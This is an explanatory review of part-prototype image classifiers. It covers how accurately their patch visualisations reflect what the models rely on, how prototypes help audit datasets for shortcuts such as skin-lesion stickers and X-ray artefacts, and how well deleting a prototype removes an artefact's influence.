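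Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much transformer-based networks depend on this mixing. They encoded each region that a network uses in its explanations separately, removing all other patches from the input. Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell by 40 percentage points for a transformer version of ProtoPNet and by 82 points, almost to chance, for ProtoViT, whose groups of small squares were supposed to follow body parts more closely.

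Part of such a drop is expected, since the networks had not been trained on isolated regions. But retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only some of the lost accuracy. In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the mean colour, and the evidence that the existing networks assigned to that part stayed at 75–95% of its original value. That remaining evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

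### Tracing the score back through the network

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replace the enlarged map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which works backwards from a prototype's score to the pixels. It starts with the score $s$ and assigns all of it to the winning cell, the one with the highest similarity. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell's latent patch, called channels. If $z_c$ is the patch's value in channel $c$ and $p_c$ the prototype's, the channel's share is

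$$R_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\varepsilon}\,s,\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{(z_c-p_c)^2+\varepsilon}.$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Channels in which the patch and the prototype agree closely get most of the score. For example, if three channels have squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, their weights are about 100, 25 and 4, so a score of 4 splits into roughly 3.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

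PRP passes relevance through the remaining layers using rules from an older method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). At each layer, down to the pixels, LRP divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The resulting heat map depends on the backbone's weights and can highlight two separate areas that both influenced the winning cell.

Gautam and colleagues demonstrate the difference on watermarked horse photographs from PASCAL VOC. One training photograph shows a horse on green grass, with the watermark in the lower left corner. ProtoPNet's enlarged map for one of the horse prototypes highlights that corner, so either the grass or the text could be responsible. The PRP map assigns high relevance to the text. On a test photograph, the enlarged map for the same prototype spreads over the whole image, while PRP again picks out the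 watermark. Other prototypes of the class respond to the horse's features, a rider and grass.

A heat map alone doesn't prove that the text caused the match, so Gautam and colleagues also ran a relevance ordering test on 50 photographs from their stop sign experiments. They started from a random image and restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by each heat map. The similarity scores rose faster with PRP's order than with the enlarged map's.

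### PRP's own assumptions

PRP is more closely tied to the network than enlargement is, but other reasonable rules would produce different maps. For example, PRP's rule for convolutional layers counts only positive contributions, so a region that reduced the match disappears from the map. If a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3, 1 and −2, the basic LRP rule passes on 3, 1 and −2, while PRP passes on 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

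The channel rule is also debatable. It weights each channel by how closely the two vectors agree, so a channel close to zero in both counts as a strong match, although this may only mean that both images lack some feature. When PRP visualises a prototype on its own source photograph, the two vectors are identical, so every channel gets the same weight whether or not it carries any information.

Carmichael and colleagues repeated the relevance ordering test on two of their own networks and got mixed results. They measured the area under the curve of similarity scores as pixels are restored, where higher is better. With part of a ResNet-18 as the backbone, PRP scored 0.95 and the enlarged map 0.88. With part of a ResNet-50, PRP scored 0.34 and the enlarged map 0.42. Their networks use cosine distance, while PRP's channel rule is based on squared differences, which might put PRP at a disadvantage.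 But this mismatch was present with both backbones, so it can't fully explain the mixed results.

### When the crop makes a model look biased

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the visualizations of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by deleting pixels. For each prototype and photograph, they masked up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those a heat map ranked highest, and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original cell. The score should drop sharply if the heat map has found the right pixels. They compared enlargement with PRP and SmoothGrads, which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image.

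*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a shorter paper by the same researchers, added a baseline of random heat maps. The table shows the share of the score that remained on test photographs (lower is better), averaged over all mask sizes up to 2%.

| Network and dataset | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 74% | 70% | 68% | 94% |
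| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 71% | 61% | 66% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 88% | 68% | 71% | 94% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), full bird photographs | 95% | 65% | 82% | 98% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 91% | 71% | 84% | 97% |

Enlargement did worst of the three methods in every row, and for ProtoTree on birds it was barely better than chance. The methods' results were closer on cropped bird photographs, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even an imprecise map overlaps it.

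CUB-200-2011 includes an outline of every bird, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could check how often the highlighted pixels missed the bird. They took the top 2% of pixels and called a patch irrelevant if less than 5% of them fell inside the outline. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches on test photographs were irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, and only one prototype was irrelevant. In one example, the enlarged map suggests that the network is comparing tree branches, while PRP shows that the bird matters too. Someone who trusted the enlarged maps would have wrongly concluded that the network mostly looks at the background.

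This result is strong evidence against the enlarged map, but it doesn't show that ProtoTree ignores the background. Under the 5% rule, a patch counts as relevant even if nine tenths of its pixels are leaves. The test also covers only the top 2% of pixels, and on full bird photographs ProtoTree's matches kept 65% of their score on average when the pixels PRP selected were masked. Some of the pixels behind the remaining score could lie outside the bird.

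The crop does not account for every sign of bias. For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, 15.4% of the prototypes appeared irrelevant under enlargement, and 10% still did under PRP. With ResNet-50, the figures were 2.0% and 1.3%. The backbone seems to affect how much a network relies on background, even on cropped photographs.

More recent work has adopted PRP partly for these reasons. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses it instead of enlargement and cites the comparison by Xu-Darme and colleagues. *ProtoMask* (2025) also uses PRP but ties each prototype to a segmented region of the image, such as a bird's head, so that an inaccurate heat map matters less. However, many of its segments covered a large part of the object, which reduces this benefit.

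### Changing pixels outside the rectangle

If a match depends on the rectangle that a person sees, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph of a bird, they selected the prototype with the highest score and drew its rectangle, using the top 10% of the enlarged map instead of 5%. They then ran a 40-step adversarial attack, an algorithm that makes many small pixel changes chosen to lower that score. The attack could alter only pixels outside the rectangle.

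The benchmark measures how far the rectangle moved, calculated as 100% minus the overlap between the old and new rectangles as a share of their combined area. It also measures the relative fall in the prototype's score, how many more prototypes of other classes now outscore it, and the loss of accuracy. The table gives the results for networks with ResNet-34 backbones. TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, projects latent patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances.

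| Network | Shift of rectangle | Fall in score | Additional rivals ahead | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

All four networks were affected, so none of their rectangles contains everything the match depends on. TesNet was affected least, and it did about as well without its special loss terms, so Sacha and colleagues attribute its robustness to how it measures similarity. ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% with a VGG-16 backbone, which they attribute to a narrower receptive field.

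The attack shows that, in the worst case, pixels outside the rectangle can change a match. It doesn't show how much those pixels contribute in an unaltered photograph. Neural networks are also sensitive to adversarial changes in general, and the benchmark doesn't separate this sensitivity from the effect of a badly placed rectangle.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They passed each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles of some training images with grey or noise. With both changes, ProtoPNet's score fell by 1.7% instead of 23.7%, and its accuracy before the attack stayed at 76.5%. ProtoPool improved much less, with a fall of 8.4% instead of 11.2%. The second pass made training about 40% slower on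 average.

The random rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% on birds but barely changed it on cars, from 28.4% to 28.3%. On cars, the improvement came only with the penalty.

### Limiting what each cell can see

Another solution is to build the network so that a cell cannot depend on distant pixels. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet by cutting off the backbone at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are still small. They calculate each cell's receptive field exactly and show that region as the patch. To make a heat map, they give each pixel the highest score of any cell whose receptive field contains it.

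The table shows results on full CUB-200-2011 photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels that the relevance ordering test had to restore before the original score returned, so lower is better.

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed: PixPNet's map | Pixels needed: enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, cut at fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
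| VGG-13, cut at fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, cut at fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, cut at fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, cut at fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

The two VGG-16 rows give the clearest comparison. Reducing the average receptive field from about half of the photograph to a sixth lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 9.7%, roughly the area of a 70-pixel square, lowered accuracy by 4.8 points compared with VGG-19. These losses are modest, but they mean that PixPNet's most accurate versions show "parts" that cover most of the image. The smaller fields also made prototypes less stable when the researchers added noise to the photographs.

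Comparisons with older networks are less certain than these. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that none of the successors they checked had a separate validation set. Accuracy figures obtained this way tend to be too high. PixPNet avoids this problem because it was tuned on photographs outside the test set.

Djoumessi and colleagues built Proto-BagNet, which combines prototypes with the 33-pixel version of Brendel and Bethge's BagNet. They trained it to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. The model has five prototypes for healthy eyes and five for diseased ones, and it averages the five best matches for each prototype instead of keeping only the best one.

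Proto-BagNet's accuracy on 498 test scans was 96.8%, compared with 99.8% for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. Nearly all of the difference came from missed disease. Of the 248 scans with drusen, Proto-BagNet missed about 15 and ProtoPNet missed one. In a clinic, that could matter more than the 3-point gap suggests. The receptive field was only part of the cause, since a plain BagNet reached 98.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other changes also trade off against accuracy.

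The patches account for almost all of the classification. When the researchers masked everything except the five best squares for each of the ten prototypes, leaving at most 22% of the scan visible, the AUROC stayed at 0.992. On 40 scans annotated by an ophthalmologist, 84% of the squares selected by the disease prototypes contained drusen. Drusen are small enough to fit within 33 pixels, so the design suits this task better than it would suit detecting a sign that extends across the retina.

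For transformers, Tomczyk and colleagues propose IsoPartFormer, which divides the object into six parts and encodes each one without access to the others. Two parts can exchange information only in a separate term, which the explanation attributes to the pair. IsoPartFormer's mean accuracy over 11 datasets was higher than that of earlier interpretable transformers, but its main version has a very large backbone, which may account for some of the advantage. When the researchers painted over a part, the part kept 3% of its evidence, all from the painted area.

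## Using patches to find artefacts in a dataset

Patches can help people find artefacts. For example, if a network's most heavily weighted patch for "cow" shows a photographer's logo, someone looking at the patch is unlikely to miss the problem. An audit has to check both whether the dataset contains an artefact and whether the model relies on it, and these questions need different evidence.

The auditor ranks a class's prototypes by weight, looks at many matches for each one, and counts the matches by class and data source. The auditor then forms a hypothesis about what a prototype responds to, and tests it by inserting the suspected feature into images, or removing it from them, and measuring how much the predictions change.

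### What each step can establish

A match with a high-weight prototype adds a lot to the class score, but the weight doesn't measure how often matches occur. If every match scores 1, a prototype with a weight of 2 that matches 1% of a class's images adds 0.02 to the average logit, while one with a weight of 0.5 that matches half of the images adds 0.25. Ranking by weight can also miss an artefact that the network has spread over dozens of prototypes with modest weights. Prototypes with zero weight are worth checking too, because they may show artefacts in the dataset that this model doesn't use.

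The auditor needs to see many matches for each prototype because one prototype can match different kinds of patches. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compares ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third network on mammograms, and reports that even the relevant prototypes were not fully pure. Even with many matches, the auditor has to guess which shared property caused them, as with ProtoConcepts. Badly placed crops can also exaggerate a network's reliance on the background, as they did for ProtoTree.

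When one class is much larger than another, it takes many matches to tell whether a prototype is linked to a particular class. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, used 19,298 photographs of benign skin lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from ISIC, a public archive. Ten images drawn at random from this set would all be benign 29% of the time, so ten benign matches are weak evidence that a prototype is linked to the benign class. A hundred random images would all be benign only about once in 200,000 draws.

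*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates much of the counting. It splits the embeddings of a vision foundation model into separate visual concepts and sorts these into "target", "context" and "bias" by their meaning and how strongly they correlate with the class labels. It detected the known background bias in Waterbirds and found unannotated objects that often appear with a class in ImageNet photographs.

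A count describes the dataset and can't show that a model relies on the artefact. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-cancer classifier whose training images never contained the artefact, a synthetic microscope lens. They audited it on sets of photographs in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. One common audit method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the artefact from a layer's activations. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, this method attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, although the skin-cancer classifier could not have learned to use it.

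Their own method, ICON, analyses all the listed artefacts and the classes together, and assigns any shared variation in the activations to whichever contributes most. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. When the researchers trained other models with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, the lens's share in the final output rose to 43%. An auditor still has to list the artefact beforehand, although ICON reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained.

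Forming the hypothesis takes knowledge of the subject. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that relied on a concept named "wiring" to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The images that best matched the concept showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These mainly show that a doctor already suspected the patient was ill, but a layperson might take them for signs of disease.

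Only an intervention tests reliance directly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for an artefact $a$ and a class $j$:

$$P\big(f(x+a)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class predicted for an image $x$ without the artefact, and $x+a$ is the same image with the artefact added. For the invented logo, the score is the share of photographs not labelled "cow" that become "cow" when the logo is added. Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as proof that a model relied on the artefact, and a score below 0.1 as proof that it didn't.

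Inserting an artefact can change a classifier's prediction even when removing it does not. With the hypothetical classifier that detects muzzles or logos, pasting a logo onto a sheep photograph changes the prediction, but erasing the logo from the cow photographs would not, because the cows' muzzles are also visible.

Editing an image can itself disturb a classifier, as the grey filling in ACE may do. In 2021, Nauta and colleagues instead used an inpainting model, which fills a hole in an image with plausible pixels. To check the method, they inpainted random ovals in photographs that had no artefact and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

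### Text, casts and camera angles in X-rays

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on three X-ray collections and on the skin lesions. PIP-Net learns its first prototypes without class labels, so these show recurring features whether or not they help with the diagnosis. One prototype from the hip X-rays matched text in the upper right corner of a few images. The researchers suggest using such prototypes to check that a hospital has removed everything that identifies a patient.

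In the ankle X-rays, a prototype that counted towards "fracture" matched casts and splints. The X-rays showing them came from follow-up visits, which the hospital had meant to exclude. Deleting every match would mostly solve the problem, but it would also remove a few images that showed only soft tissue.

The third collection, MURA, labels bone X-rays "normal" or "abnormal". Most of the prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal, such as screws, plates and artificial shoulders. The dataset counts metal as an abnormality, so this isn't an artefact. These prototypes did expose a labelling error, an image labelled "normal" that contained metal. A prototype for "normal" matched rotated text, which might be a shortcut.

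These findings are about the data. The researchers tested the network's reliance on only two suspected shortcuts, one of them in the hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that supported "fracture", 20 matched only one camera view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. These patients often have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts the diagnosis fairly well.

A camera angle cannot be pasted into an X-ray, so the researchers switched off the prototypes tied to that view by setting their class weights to zero. Roughly half of the images with the view then scored zero for both classes, so PIP-Net abstained. The network therefore had no other evidence for those images. But a prototype might match only this view because it detects fractures as they look from that angle, in which case switching it off would discard valid evidence. X-rays of unbroken hips taken from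 the same angle would help show whether the prototypes detect the angle itself or fractures seen from it.

### Coloured stickers beside skin lesions

The other suspected shortcut was the coloured stickers in the ISIC photographs, which serve as colour calibration charts. They appear in 8,973 (46%) of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. In 2021, Nauta and colleagues cut stickers out of benign photographs and pasted them into malignant ones, leaving out cases where the sticker would cover part of the lesion. An ordinary VGG-16 classifier then mistook significantly more malignant lesions for benign ones.

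Nauta and colleagues searched PIP-Net's prototypes for the stickers. They counted a prototype as related to stickers if at least 20% of its matches overlapped a sticker, and found 43. They set the weights of all 43 to zero. The table shows how many test images PIP-Net classified correctly before and after this change.

| Test images | All prototypes on | Sticker prototypes off |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
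| All without stickers | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Benign, with stickers | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with an inserted sticker | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The test set contained 361 malignant images. PIP-Net classified about 242 of them correctly when they were unaltered, but only 33 after a sticker was added. With the sticker prototypes disabled, it classified about 250 correctly without a sticker and 237 with one. The overall accuracy of 94.1% did not reveal the problem, and the stickers even inflated it, because the network classified every benign image with a sticker correctly.

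This is strong evidence that PIP-Net relied on the stickers and that most of their influence passed through the 43 prototypes. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have discovered the stickers, because the researchers already knew about them and located them with masks from earlier work. They argue that a person could have found the 43 prototypes by hand, because only 119 prototypes had any influence on the result.

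The test may also have missed other artefacts. With the sticker prototypes off, PIP-Net still recognised 99.9% of the benign images with stickers, compared with 93.8% of those without. The lesions in the sticker images may be easier to classify. But if many of these images came from the same source, they could also share other features, such as lighting, that the remaining prototypes detect. Pasting a sticker into a malignant image would not reproduce those features.

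*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) approaches the same problem with phrases instead of patches. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and a separate model scores how much better each description fits that image than other images. Training then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. After training on photographs of plants and animals, the vision-language model described some of the skin images with phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture", though nobody had told it about stickers.

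To remove affected images, the researchers grouped similar phrases and ranked the groups by how well they identified SONIC, a collection in the archive showing benign lesions photographed with stickers. They deleted the 6,463 training images flagged using the top ten groups, then retrained a linear classifier. Of the flagged images, 95.5% were affected (precision), and the flags caught 83.4% of all affected images (recall).

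The researchers then pasted stickers into malignant images that the classifier had got right. This caused errors in 74.9% of cases before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards. The two rates come from slightly different sets of images, because each classifier was tested only on images it had originally classified correctly.

The filtered classifier was still wrong more than half the time. If the precision and recall apply to the training images, around 1,200 images with stickers remained, all benign, so a sticker still predicted "benign" perfectly. Part of the improvement may also come from deleting over 6,000 mostly benign images, which makes "malignant" more common in the training data and could make any classifier less likely to predict "benign". Deleting the same number of benign images without stickers would show how large this effect is.

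By a comparable measure, switching off prototypes worked much better. Inserting a sticker reduced PIP-Net's correct malignant diagnoses by a net 86% before the change and 5% afterwards. The two studies used different classifiers, so this doesn't prove that the technique is better in general. S²COPE's phrases are easy to search, but choosing them required labels for the affected collection. An auditor who didn't know about SONIC would have had to read the phrases to pick out the suspicious ones.

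### Comparing datasets through shared prototypes

An auditor who looks at one dataset sees mainly its most common features. Van Noord (2023), in *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison*, instead learns a single set of prototypes from two or more datasets and counts how often each prototype occurs in each dataset. His method, ProtoSim, adds a layer to the end of a vision transformer. If the rows of $Z$ are the image's latent patches and the rows of $P$ are the prototypes, the layer computes

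$$A=\text{Gumbel-Softmax}(PZ^\top),\qquad \hat Z=A^\top P.$$

As in other label-free training, the network learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image, but its backbone stays fixed. By the end of training, each column of $A$ selects one prototype, so the layer replaces every latent patch with a prototype. A prototype counts as specific to a dataset if more than 95% of its occurrences are in that dataset.

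Van Noord compared ImageNet with PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million images whose makers had tried to exclude people. Several of the method's 8,192 prototypes showed people, and over 99% of the images these prototypes matched came from ImageNet. The few matches in PASS included a man photographed from behind while holding a beach ball and a person in a faded Polaroid. The comparison confirmed that PASS contains almost no people and revealed some that its makers had missed.

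In a comparison of three art collections, some prototypes specific to New York's Metropolitan Museum matched tape measures and colour charts, which are traces of how the museum photographs its objects. If someone combined the collections and trained a classifier to recognise, say, Egyptian fragments, the classifier could use colour charts as a shortcut. The prototypes reveal this risk before training, but they don't show whether a classifier would use the charts.

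Van Noord also tested how much a classifier depends on individual prototypes. He trained ProtoSim on ImageNet alone, with a linear classifier on top, and took the 100 classes most strongly associated with a single prototype. Setting each class's most frequent prototype to zero lowered accuracy on that class by 22.6 percentage points on average.

This shows that the linear classifier used many of these prototypes, but not that any of them is an artefact, because removing a prototype for a real part of the object would also lower accuracy. Zeroing a prototype avoids the unnatural pixels of an edited photograph, but it removes everything the prototype matches. If a prototype covered both a fish and the hand holding it, the test wouldn't show which of them mattered.

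### Artefact prototypes for tissue slides

Pathologists scan tissue slides into images so large that software has to process them in patches. Some patches show pen marks, blur or the edge of the glass instead of usable tissue. Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far from the Tree*, look for these defects with prototypes that need no labelled examples. Their method, Artefact Prototype Learning (APL), assumes that defective patches are unusual and measures this in three ways:

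- the angle between a patch's embedding and the average direction of all the embeddings
- the average angle to its 20 nearest neighbours
- the Mahalanobis distance from the average, which allows for the embeddings varying more in some directions than in others

A patch becomes a candidate if it is among the most extreme 1% on at least two of these measures. APL clusters the candidates by cosine similarity, and the average of each cluster becomes an artefact prototype $\mathbf a_k$. Eight further clusters of ordinary patches supply tissue prototypes $\mathbf t_l$. Each patch $\mathbf x$ then gets the score

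$$m=\max_k\cos(\mathbf x,\mathbf a_k)-\max_l\cos(\mathbf x,\mathbf t_l).$$

The program labels patches above 0.1 as artefacts and those below 0.02 as tissue, and leaves the rest unlabelled. It then trains a simple classifier on these labels. The researchers fitted APL to ovarian cancer slides from one hospital and tested it on 15 other slides where people had marked the defects.

APL reached an AUROC of 0.90, and HistoART, a network trained on labelled defects, reached 0.91. Only 11.4% of the patches were defective, so the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more informative. It is higher when a method ranks defective patches above the many good ones, and random scores would give about 0.11. APL reached 0.75 and HistoART 0.69, but with so few slides the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The score $m$ alone reached 0.73, so most of APL's performance comes from the prototypes.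 The table gives the AUPRC for particular defects.

| Defect | APL | HistoART | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| Dark spot | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.030 |
| Slide edge | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| Pen mark | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Fold in the tissue | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
| Blood | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

APL nearly always missed folds and blood, and it flagged dead tissue, which is unusual but can be medically important. It also performed worse on a mixed set of slides from 11 institutions, where its AUROC was 0.84 when fitted to those slides and 0.75 when fitted to the single hospital's slides. HistoART's was 0.92. On the mixed slides, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC of 0.39, so defective patches tended to be closer to the average than good tissue was.

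APL looks for technical defects, which may not be associated with any diagnosis. An auditor would still have to count the flagged patches by diagnosis and hospital to find a potential shortcut. Agasi and colleagues also did not test whether removing the patches improves a diagnostic model. APL can find a defect only if it is rare. The coloured stickers appear in 41% of the skin photographs, so a search for the most unusual 1% of patches could easily miss them.

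### When the artefact is missing from the test image

A model can make a mistake because an artefact is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, a standard heat map called Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but it could not have highlighted the missing square.

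Bacha and George therefore traced the mistake back to the training images. For any labelled image, one can calculate the gradient of the loss, which indicates how the network's parameters would have to change to improve its answer. Their score for a training image is

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{test image}),\ \nabla_\theta L(\text{training image})\big).$$

A high score means learning from the training image would improve the answer for the test image, and a negative score means it would make the answer worse. The researchers then calculated how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the pixel map highlighted the square rather than the animal.

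One example is weak evidence, so they varied how common the artefact was. In a dataset of dogs, ships and cars, they added a square to between 0% and 100% of the dog training images, then tested the network on ship images with the square added. As more dog images had the square, the network labelled more ships "dog", and more of the highlighted pixels in the training images fell inside the square.

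In a third experiment, the network took one more training step on an image with all but the 10% most highlighted pixels removed. This lowered the loss on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of the pixels. The maps therefore identify pixels that affect learning, although random pixels produced about half the reduction.

A part-prototype network trained on the sheep and cows might well have a prototype for the red square, and someone looking through all the sheep prototypes would notice it. But an explanation of a single test photograph usually shows the strongest matches, and the square would not be among them.

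### Artefacts that have no patch of their own

A logo or a sticker occupies only part of an image, so a patch can contain it. Other artefacts cover the whole image. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds slight random noise to every pixel to imitate the traces of scanners. Every patch of such an image contains the artefact, but a person cannot see it, just as they cannot see the traces that a camera or JPEG compression leaves.

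ProtoSim can represent some of these features, because its transformer also produces one vector for the whole image. One of its prototypes seemed to stand for motion blur and another for a blurred background. But people can see both effects by comparing several photographs, which isn't true of faint noise.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether other post-hoc explanations (heat maps, TCAV scores and lists of influential training images) reveal a blurred background that a model relies on. Heat maps and TCAV could reveal a text tag or a pattern of stripes if the user knew what to look for, but even then they were poor at revealing the blur. The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it.

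The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the model relied on an artefact and nobody had warned the participants, the median answer was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none. After a warning, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other two. The study didn't include prototypes, so it is only indirect evidence about them. Still, influential training images, like prototypes, are examples shown to a person, and they didn't lead people to reject the model.

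Hospitals stain and scan tissue slides differently, which creates a diffuse artefact that matters in practice. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that embeddings from current pathology models predict the contributing hospital with high accuracy. As with the pneumonia X-rays, a classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut when a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Counting patches by source still reveals this risk, even if nobody can see the difference in a patch.

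Testing for reliance requires a different intervention because there is no object to insert. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) changed the training set instead of the images. They trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals and raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, from none to the maximum. They kept the number of training slides constant and always tested on slides without the correlation, so any loss of accuracy would indicate reliance on the hospital.

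Accuracy fell as the correlation rose for most combinations of embedding model and classifier, but by very different amounts. On breast cancer slides, average accuracy over all correlation levels was 89% with embeddings from the CONCH model and 62% with those from KAIKO. These averages also reflect the general quality of the embeddings. The researchers then tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and spread from the embeddings. It lowered average accuracy in 34 of 48 combinations and raised it in the other 14.

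## Removing an artefact by removing its prototype

An auditor who finds a prototype that shows an artefact can try deleting that prototype. A ProtoPNet computes its class scores only from its prototypes, so the deletion should end the artefact's influence, but only if no other prototype detects it. Switching off PIP-Net's sticker prototypes removed most of the stickers' influence, but a similar deletion failed in experiments on ProtoPNet that Gautam and colleagues published in 2021.

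### A yellow square on every stop sign

The experiments used LISA, a collection of traffic signs filmed from a moving car, grouped into five classes. The researchers pasted a yellow square that looked like a sticky note onto every stop sign in the training images. They trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone and ten prototypes per class, then tested it on stop signs with the square ("marked") and without it ("clean"). It recognised 100% of the marked signs but 6.5% of the clean ones.

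In the enlarged similarity maps, none of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square, but two seemed to include part of it. The researchers deleted each prototype and each pair in turn, and accuracy on marked signs fell only when at least one of these two was missing. Deleting both lowered it to 21.6% and raised accuracy on clean signs to 38.2%, so the square no longer seemed to help the network.

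The researchers then refitted the last layer, leaving the backbone and the remaining eight prototypes unchanged. Accuracy on marked signs went back up to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%, so the remaining prototypes must also have carried information about the square.

Every stop sign in the training data has the square, so the refit favours any remaining prototype that responds to it even slightly. Suppose one scores 2.0 on marked stop signs and 1.5 on other signs. A weight of 1 gives the stop signs an advantage of 0.5, and a weight of 8 increases it to 4. ProtoPNet's last-layer penalty doesn't apply to this weight.

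Deletion also can't teach the network what a stop sign looks like. Networks trained on data that included some clean stop signs recognised about 95% of clean test signs, far more than 38.2%. It isn't obvious why deletion raised accuracy on clean signs. Similarity scores are never negative, so at least one of the deleted prototypes must have favoured another class over "stop".

### Half the signs, and a deliberate attack

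In a second run, only half of the training stop signs had the square. In a third, the researchers imitated an attack by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelling those images "speed limit". They again deleted the prototypes that seemed to show the square, two for "stop" in the second run and one for "speed limit" in the third. The table shows how many stop signs each network recognised.

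| Training data | Test signs | Before deletion | After deletion | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | Marked | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Square on all stop signs | Clean | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | Marked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square on half | Clean | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Attack | Marked | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Attack | Clean | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

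When half the signs carried the square, deleting its prototype changed almost nothing. A score of 100% on marked signs is ambiguous here, because the network could be using the square, the sign itself or both. But the network still scored higher on marked signs than on clean ones, by 5.4 percentage points before the deletion and 5.5 after it.

The attack gives clearer evidence, because the square and the sign point to different classes. After deletion and refitting, the network still misclassified 97.5% of marked stop signs. Its accuracy on clean signs stayed at about 96% throughout, so that measure did not reveal the problem.

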